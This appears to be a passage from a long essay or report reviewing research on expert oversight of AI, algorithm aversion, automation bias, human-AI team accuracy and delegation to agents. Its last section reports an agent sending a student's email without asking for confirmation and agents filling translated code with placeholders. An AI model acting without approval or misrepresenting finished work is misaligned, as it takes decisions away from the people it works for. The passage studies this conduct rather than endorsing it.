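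Hersh had full control over whether to check her brief, so she doesn't fit this description. Looking up the 15 quotations from court decisions would have taken her two and a half hours, at ten minutes each. A lawyer in Delaware comes closer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that his co-counsel sent him a brief with invented authorities at the last minute, and that he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers on the case had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

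The breast radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had under three minutes per patient and mostly dismissed their AI's results. If their hospital had expected them to rely on those results at the same pace, they would have been worse off than the Delaware lawyer, signing for results they had no time to investigate. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He concluded that such policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable by giving it a human supervisor. One reason oversight is difficult is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

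A follow-up to the juror experiment shows that visible care can reduce blame without improving results. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 people who read about a malpractice case involving a radiologist and an AI. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty when she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she had reviewed it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. A second look may well catch errors in practice, but a hospital could require one for its effect on juries without ever finding out whether it does.

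A signature can still be useful when it adds no expertise. It gives a harmed client someone to question, as DEWR questioned Deloitte, and it gives the signer a reason to refuse work she can't vouch for. It is less certain that signing makes people check more. US cases involving lawyers kept rising after years of publicised fines, though they might have risen faster without the fines.

So the objection holds only when the signer lacks the evidence, time or authority to say no. Suppose an editor gives the reporter one hour to approve an agent's report on all 5,000 documents. She can confirm the payments in that time, but she can't rule out an innocent explanation for them. If she can cut the bribery claim and publish only the payments, her byline reflects real oversight of the published story, but if the editor insists on keeping the claim, she is mainly there to take the blame.

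## Are experts too cautious about AI?

Experts are probably too cautious about using AI for predictions they make repeatedly and can later check against outcomes. People have long overruled forecasts that were better than their own in this kind of work. That history is weaker evidence of excessive caution in interpretive work that has no agreed right answer. Experts also make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong AI output.

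### Professionals compared with formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Each compared clinical prediction, in which professionals judged each case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combined a few facts in a fixed way. The predictions were about people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would earn good grades. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

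A 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at 13%. The two methods were about equally accurate in many studies, but a formula costs less to use.

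Much of the advantage seems to come from consistency. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how individual clinicians had diagnosed patients from a personality test. The formulas tended to be more accurate than the clinicians themselves because they applied the same rule to every patient.

This is awkward for experts, because weighing evidence is one of the tasks they most want to keep. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in the 1970s that people are good at choosing which facts matter, while formulas are better at combining them. On that view, the reporter with the 5,000 leaked documents should decide which features of a contract might point to corruption, such as a single bidder or a very short deadline. A formula should then combine those features to rank the contracts.

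Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The reporter has this kind of knowledge when a source tells her something that isn't in the files. But people tend to see exceptions too often, and then lose more by overruling the formula than they gain.

Unlike a formula, however, a language model can give different answers to the same question, as Kelly and colleagues' tests showed. Meehl's result therefore doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot asked to weigh evidence, though it would apply to a formula the chatbot helped someone build and test.

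### Why people turn down good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

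Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Lay people changed their numerical estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. But national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their jobs, relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The professionals also gave little weight to advice from people, so they may have been overconfident rather than hostile to algorithms.

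People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the type of task. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective. Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2019) found that people resist medical AI partly because, as Wheeler and colleagues put it, they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances. According to Angelini and Lyrvall, that resistance fell when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

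These four studies show that people's reasons for refusing an algorithm can have little to do with how accurate it is. They don't show that experts are wrong to refuse today's AI, because most participants were lay people and the algorithms were much simpler.

### Radiologists with an AI that was more accurate than most of them

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists gives more direct evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to estimate the probability that patients had certain chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied what else they saw: the patient's clinical history, an AI's prediction, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray.

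The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing a prediction did narrow the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues described each final estimate with an equation in odds, where a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4:

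final odds = (AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined this evidence correctly with their own judgment would give each a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own judgment a weight (d) of 0.88. They call giving far too little weight to the AI "automation neglect".

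Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 10. Her estimate should rise to 91%. With b at 0.26, she multiplies the odds by only about 1.8, and her estimate rises to about 65%.

The radiologists also didn't account for the fact that the AI's estimate was based on the same X-ray they had seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30%. By itself, that estimate should make a radiologist more suspicious. But if she has already seen a worrying shadow, she might expect a good AI to give 60%, so 30% should make her less suspicious. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

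These mistakes explain why the average effect was close to zero. The AI helped when it rated a condition as very unlikely, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but lowered the accuracy of those who were confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed diagnosis. For one condition, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's prediction.

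*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), a reanalysis of data from 159 of the radiologists, also reports a gain from choosing between the AI, the radiologist and both. When radiologists' time was free, the gain was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. When their time cost enough, the best policy was to use the AI alone.

### A rule for dividing cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a simpler rule for yes-or-no questions. It needs an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, then accepting its answer will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person is right after seeing x. The AI should decide alone when

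V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and the person should decide the rest.

They tested the rule in 2024 with members of the US public, who used GPT-4o to help them judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, it was no better than a coin toss, but the participants, who could search online, were right about 62% of the time. When the AI was more confident, people would have done better to accept its answer. The rule assigned the AI every statement that the AI rated below 33% or above 69%.

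The table shows the results, along with the researchers' predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with access to web search.

| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Person, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | Not given |
| Person, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the person with its estimate | 74.9% | 86.7% |

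With GPT-4o, dividing the statements between the AI and people worked best, and showing people the AI's estimate for their share made little difference. Accuracy was 74.7% without the estimate. With the newer model, the share of statements left to people drops from 45.5% to 13.9%, and they contribute almost nothing. Letting people make every decision would lower accuracy by more than three points compared with the AI alone. This prediction assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

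The participants underused the AI for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave its estimates roughly the right weight but were too sure of their own judgement. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

To use this rule, the reporter would need an AI that gave a calibrated probability of corruption for each contract. Checking the calibration would require hundreds of contracts already known to be clean or corrupt. A tax authority might have such records, but a reporter investigating one company doesn't.

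### When experts trust a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead a person to miss something because a machine didn't flag it, or to act on the machine's wrong recommendation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated only about 45% correctly.

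Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar result in business analysis, in an experiment where management consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (Dawid, Harting and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultants worked about 25% faster and produced better solutions on 18 tasks that suited the model. On a complex task that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

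Newer models could probably solve that task, but they fail on others, and a consultant may not know in advance which ones. The "textbook Bell's palsy" case in DAYJOB posed the same difficulty. An expert who is cautious about all such tasks will miss some easy gains but avoid mistakes like these.

People also put in less effort when an AI's answer sounds certain. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it put the probability at 50%. Spending less time made sense in the experiment because the AI's probabilities were calibrated. It would be risky with a chatbot, since Kelly and colleagues found that models gave most of their wrong answers without expressing any doubt.

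The radiologists in one experiment gave the AI too little weight, and those in another made errors by following it. Telling experts to trust AI more would help in the first situation but do harm in the second. They need calibrated reliance, which means relying on the AI only where it is likely to be right.

### Whether people and AI do better together

As a compromise, many experts prefer to take advice from the AI and make the final decision themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 106 earlier experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

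On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Two tasks from a single study, with the same type of participants and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

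| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Whether experts are too cautious depends partly on whether they or the AI would do the task better. If the AI is better, an expert who insists on making the final decision will probably make the result worse, even though her involvement feels like a safeguard. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should be involved at all in such cases. If the expert is better, she is right to keep the decision, because handing it over would make the result worse. There is little support for refusing even to look at the AI's answer, because people with AI did better on average than people without it.

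The type of work also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results, though, and could be due to chance. Analysis might count as creating something, since it usually ends in a written report.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, they found much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better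 when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is closer to how reporters and scientists already divide their work.

Peer-reviewed studies take a long time to appear, so the 2026 update still mostly describes models that are no longer current. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

Experimental design may partly explain the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments gave participants no way to learn from experience, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Those that gave feedback had somewhat better results, and feedback together with explanations from the AI was associated with human–AI combinations that outperformed both the person and the AI alone. The experiments also differed in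 other ways, so feedback may not have caused the better results.

Some combinations of experts and AI do succeed. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI used scans taken without contrast dye to look for a type of tumour that normally shows up only after the dye is injected. The radiologists and the AI each did better with the other's help.

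### Newer evidence from practising doctors

Two randomised trials led by Ethan Goh tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors with written cases. In the first, published in 2024, 50 US doctors diagnosed the cases, and access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. The median was 76% for those who could use it alongside their usual resources and 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, although the researchers, not the doctors, had written its instructions.

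In the second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided what to do next for a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case. Doctors seemed able to use AI for a judgement closer to higher-level analysis, though their scores depended on a panel of experts' view of what a good answer should include.

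Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used a hospital system's records to follow nearly 400 radiologists as they began using an AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms, or blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change.

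The radiologists may have been too cautious at first and then learned when to trust the AI, or they may have become complacent. The fall in rejections doesn't show which, because it doesn't show who was right. Some evidence suggests that they too often overruled the AI by diagnosing clots it hadn't found. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days in such cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of those patients may never have had one, while in others treatment may have dissolved it.

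Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. They can't all have been relying on the AI to the right degree, unless their patients were very different.

None of these doctors used the leading models of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so doctors who underused AI then would probably lose more by underusing it now. The evidence is weaker outside medicine, where few researchers have run comparable trials with practising experts.

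### Whether there is a right answer to compare with

The case against experts is most convincing where somebody can count their mistakes, as when they predict whether a parolee will reoffend. Even in medicine, though, the correct answer often comes from other experts. Most of the chest conditions in the radiology experiment have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues treated the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer, and a radiologist who disagreed with it counted as wrong even if she was right.

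Factual questions can cause similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

Some questions in the reporter's investigation have true answers, though she may not be able to learn them all. A forensic examiner might establish whether the former employee forged a document, but she may never find out whether the company bribed officials. She also has to decide what the story should be about, which has better and worse answers but no true one. Meehl's evidence applies to the forgery question, and to the bribery question if she has many similar cases with known outcomes. Nobody can show that she would have chosen a better story by following the AI.

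But without a right answer, an expert has no evidence to show her when she is wrong, and people who never learn the outcomes of their decisions have little chance to improve. An expert who says her work can't be scored should therefore be less confident in her own judgement as well as in the AI's.

### Whether experts can recognise good AI work

An expert who can tell when the AI is right gains from using it even if it often fails, because she can take its good answers and discard the rest, as the people identifying birds did. If she can't tell, her corrections are as likely to do harm as good.

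Expertise doesn't guarantee this ability. In the radiology experiment, 48% of participants improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without it reliably predicted who would. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a later study found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically. It may therefore be more important for experts to know their own limits than to know the AI's.

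Deciding when to overrule an AI gets harder as the AI improves. An expert can easily improve a model's work when it makes many obvious mistakes, but once it makes few, she will be wrong in most of her disagreements with it. She would then need to examine each disagreement more carefully before overruling the AI, but catching the older model's errors may have taught her to trust her own judgment.

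This argument is weaker for analysis than for diagnosis, because the reporter can often check whether she or the AI is right. If the AI concludes that a payment was innocent and she disagrees, she can call the consultancy or ask for the missing survey. Participants in most of these experiments had to choose between their own opinion and the AI's, but experts who can gather more evidence don't.

### Whether experts are protecting their own position

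Experts have an obvious interest in concluding that AI can't do their jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. A radiologist who hears this has reason to notice AI's failures and forget its successes. Experts may also protect their interests through professional standards, such as rules that reserve certain decisions for licensed people.

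Yet people underuse AI even when they have nothing to protect. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no careers at stake and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, but they still overruled an AI that was more likely to be right. The radiologists' experiment suggests the same. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. A bonus that size wouldn't outweigh fears about a career, but nothing they did in the experiment could have protected their jobs anyway.

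Some experts also err in AI's favour. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. When GDPval's graders compared reports without knowing who had written them, they often preferred the AI's report to one by a member of their own profession. Experts can evidently recognise good AI work when they don't know an AI produced it, so a fair test for self-interest is to hide the source and see whether their opinion changes.

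Self-interest can make caution reasonable for the expert but wasteful for everyone else. A lawyer who could lose her licence over an AI's mistake, but gains little when it saves her client money, will use it less than the client would like. She has judged the AI's accuracy correctly, and better benchmark scores wouldn't change what she stands to lose.

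## What makes experts willing to delegate more?

People use an AI's judgement more when they can change it, even slightly. This cause has the best experimental support, although most participants were students and online workers rather than experts. For many other causes, the only evidence is what people say they want. For example, science journalists told interviewers that they would accept an AI's criticism but keep the central idea of a story. This preference doesn't show how much they would delegate to a tool that worked that way.

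### Being able to change the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked participants to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on predicting bicycle rentals.

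| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) or 73% (any change to half the forecasts) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5) or 68% (up to 2) |
| Bohlen and colleagues, 280 people online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 rentals) |

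How far people could move the forecasts made no detectable difference. Those who could move a forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only five on average. In both of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The charts had no significant effect on whether people chose the model, so having a say in the answer seems to have mattered more than having it explained. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* also suggests that having a say matters. In that 2025 experiment, more participants adopted an algorithm that recommended prices than one that set them.

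These results may not carry over to higher-level analysis, because a conclusion can't be adjusted slightly the way a numerical forecast can. If an AI writes that the construction company bribed officials, the reporter can quickly change "bribed" to "may have bribed", but that changes what the story claims. Small adjustments can also make people feel in control when they have little control, since someone who can move a forecast by only two percentiles can't correct a model that is typically off by 17.5.

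### Letting the AI do the work but keeping the last word

Many people say they want bounded autonomy, in which an AI does much of a task and a person keeps the final authority. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 uses of AI agents, from booking travel to support with emotional distress. Each respondent rated nine uses. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. For workplace and professional tasks, they wanted the AI to do everything in only 11% of ratings.

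Respondents often described both help and independent action when asked how the AI should do a task. One wanted it to work "autonomously" but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person, but others may have taken their own approval for granted. The survey therefore supports the view that bounded autonomy is a common wish, but it doesn't show how common.

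Five factors predicted how much of a task people wanted the AI to do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), after adjustment for the others:

| Factor | Difference in the amount people would delegate |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent, per point on a five-point scale | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for that task before | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.07 |
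| Worry that life would become less fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |

Concern about privacy made no independent difference. These are correlations, so raising someone's trust by a point wouldn't necessarily raise her willingness by 0.47.

The respondents were not a sample of experts. Wheeler and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and an online survey platform, and required them to have used AI. More than half were under 35, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Most of the scenarios were also everyday tasks, and a lawyer who would let an agent book her flights may still refuse to let it choose an argument.

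### Choosing between doing a task and handing it over

People don't necessarily delegate when they can either do a task by hand or ask an AI on the same screen. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 undergraduates completed 16 small tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group worked by hand, another could also ask an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

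The third group made 43% fewer clicks than the group working by hand, but the tasks took about as long because students spent the time they saved writing requests, waiting and checking the result. Even in this group, some students rarely or never used the assistant. Differences between people accounted for roughly half of the variation in its use, which suggests that a better interface alone won't get everyone to delegate equally.

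Dizon and colleagues expected students to keep risky operations for themselves, but found no significant difference in delegation between types of operation. Students sent the assistant slightly more messages about deleting records than about updating them. They may have worded those requests more carefully, which a count of messages can't show. They also had little reason to worry, because the application existed only for the experiment. A doctor deleting a real patient's record might behave differently.

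### Approving plans, tracing sources and deciding first

Some designs add a check before or after the AI does its work. They are meant to help people rely on AI in the right places, which sometimes means relying on it less.

With plan approval, an agent lists its intended steps and a person can change them before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. In one task, the plan combined two payments into a single step, and the agent always missed one of them when nobody could edit the plan. Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But in a task whose plan was already perfect, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the agent then carried it out alone.

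Supervising each step had similarly mixed results. It raised success from 6% to 23% on a travel task in which the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary, but made no significant difference to the final result on the other tasks. Involvement in both stages made the work more demanding, and neither kind significantly changed how much people trusted the agent. Approving plans may still make experts more comfortable.

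Traceable sources let a person go from a claim to the evidence for it. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted page numbers and a link to the exact place in a document. Only 3.3% of answers included a request for sources, reasoning or proof that the AI had acted, though experts who publish their work would probably ask more often. The closest experimental evidence is about explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. If the same is true of sources, a link to a bank statement should help the reporter confirm a payment, but links to 40 documents may not help her establish a pattern that suggests bribery, because she would have to read them all.

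Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them write down their own answer first. In one-off decisions, it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to *AI Watchdog*. But three versions failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People also tend to dislike it. In an earlier experiment, the versions that worked best were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome.

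*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of cognitive forcing, applied to an agent's plan, with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and others had to work out what would happen if a key step changed. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought the other exercise was more helpful. A newsroom that chose a tool by asking its reporters which was more helpful might therefore pick the less effective one.

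An expert who writes down her conclusion before seeing the AI's protects herself from its errors, but she may also give its answer too little weight when it is right. In a laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a model's forecast before making their own ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average. People who hadn't seen it ended up 19 percentiles away, and their forecasts were less accurate.

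### An AI that doesn't always give advice

Experts may be more willing to accept an AI's advice if it withholds advice on some decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One AI advised on every decision. The other withheld advice on some, and participants knew that it advised selectively. It chose when to withhold advice at random, so the advice it gave was no better than the other AI's.

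People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort a confident person needs to reconcile each recommendation with her own opinion. This explanation is consistent with the breast radiologists' complaints about getting an AI's opinion on every patient.

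The participants rated their own expertise and weren't necessarily professionals. A real tool should also stay silent for a reason, such as high uncertainty, rather than at random. Even so, this is one of the few tested changes that helped with the people most inclined to refuse advice.

### Delegating the steps that people can write down

Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, proposes dividing research by the kind of thinking each step requires. A step is codifiable if someone can break it down into explicit procedures. It needs tacit knowledge if doing it well depends on things people know but can't fully put into words, such as which questions a field considers settled. Zhang, a sociologist, recommends delegating codifiable steps that need little tacit knowledge and protecting those that need a lot:

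| Step | Codifiable | Tacit knowledge needed | Delegate to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing together existing studies | High | Low | Yes |
| Running the analysis | High | Low | Yes |
| Choosing methods and writing code | High | Medium | Yes, with oversight |
| Drafting text | Medium | Medium | Partly |
| Forming the research question | Low | High | AI assists only |
| Developing theory | Low | Very high | No |
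| Judging what matters in the field | None | Extreme | Never |

The boundary divides the work within every stage of a project. In the reporter's case, an agent could compare the prices in all the contracts, but she would decide which comparison was fair. This seems more realistic than giving whole stages to either the agent or the person. Zhang offers this division as a concept, but doesn't test whether researchers who follow it delegate more or do better work.

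Some entries also look doubtful. For example, Zhang treats combining studies as needing little tacit knowledge, but warns elsewhere that an AI doing it "does not know what matters". Combining studies also involves weighing evidence, because a summary shouldn't give a weak study the same space as a strong one.

AI has taken over steps that depend on tacit knowledge. Radiologists can't fully explain how they recognise a suspicious shadow, yet a 2019 image classifier was more accurate than most of the radiologists tested against it. The classifier learned from examples, so nobody had to write the skill down as rules. Finding a mathematical proof also depends on intuition, yet GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

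Zhang also reports evidence against a firm boundary. In one study, evaluators rated AI's research ideas as more novel than experts', though less feasible. In another, the best AI ideas beat the best human ones. He replies that AI recombines existing ideas and can't identify a genuinely new mechanism. This claim is hard to test because a critic can describe almost any new idea as a recombination in hindsight.

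"Tacit" covers two different obstacles here. Experts may be unable to describe a skill, such as reading scans, that AI can still learn from thousands of examples. Other knowledge was never recorded, such as the reporter's impression of the former employee or an editor's private doubts about a topic, and even a more capable model won't have it unless somebody supplies it. Experts would therefore do better to ask what information the AI lacks and whether anyone can check its answer, as people can with a proof, than to ask whether a step feels intuitive.

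### Whether experience makes people more willing

People who have used AI more tend to delegate more to it, but willing people also use it more, so it is hard to tell how much experience itself matters. Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have this problem. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. They seem to have moved from approving every step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

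Growing trust is one explanation for why experienced users delegate more. But users who were disappointed by the agent probably stopped using it early, which leaves the satisfied ones in the data. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also reprints Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed a setting once they knew the product.

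Experiments can separate these explanations, and one suggests that having some control over a model can make people more willing to use an algorithm again. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts with a model they either could or couldn't change. Everyone then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, thought more highly of it and were more likely to use an algorithm again. The experiment tested this only for a second round of the same task.

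Repeated use can also make people less willing to delegate. In the pricing experiment, adoption fell over successive rounds, especially for the algorithm that set prices itself. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, confident participants accepted less advice over time, even though the advice was always appropriate and nobody told them whether they had been right. They seem to have grown tired of evaluating it. The decline was smaller with the AI that sometimes stayed silent.

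The best evidence from a single profession is the hospital records of nearly 400 radiologists, who rejected far fewer of their AI's findings by the second year. Nobody appears to have repeatedly surveyed the same group of researchers or journalists through 2026. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) says that even trials of AI advice have mostly ignored how people's behaviour changes with exposure, and proposes a new trial design to measure it. Without such studies, it is uncertain how much of the growth in experts' AI use comes from greater willingness to delegate and how much from better models or pressure from employers.

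### When an agent goes too far

An agent can do a task well and still make people regret handing it over. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without first showing it to the student.

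All 20 students were concerned that the agent hadn't asked for confirmation before sending the email, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. On a five-point scale, their desire to approve the agent's actions averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust was 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other tasks. One of those tasks had higher stakes, because the agent had to identify the right version of an assignment to submit. But students could check its answer before acting on it, while the email couldn't be taken back.

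The task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected it to stop for a final review, so people may feel that an agent has overstepped even when it has followed their instructions. For the reporter, a well-written request for comment could do serious harm if it reached the construction company before she had protected her source.

The agents that translated Bun in 2026 filled the code with empty placeholders, which Jarred Sumner hadn't intended, but he kept delegating. He could see what the agents had done and reverse it, and no outsider had received the result.

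It is unclear whether overstepping damages trust more than error does. The students also rated the email task the least successful, so weaker work may explain part of the drop in trust. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways. Although the students wanted to approve emails, the damage to their trust seems to have been limited. They apparently did the tasks in the same order, and their trust was back to between 3.80 and 3.95 for the three tasks after the email.

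Errors can have a wider effect, since people in earlier experiments gave up on a whole model after seeing it make mistakes. But those people were choosing between forecasts rather than supervising an agent. To compare the effects of mistakes and unapproved actions, researchers would have to give people the same agent, randomly vary which failure occurred, and record what people delegated next.
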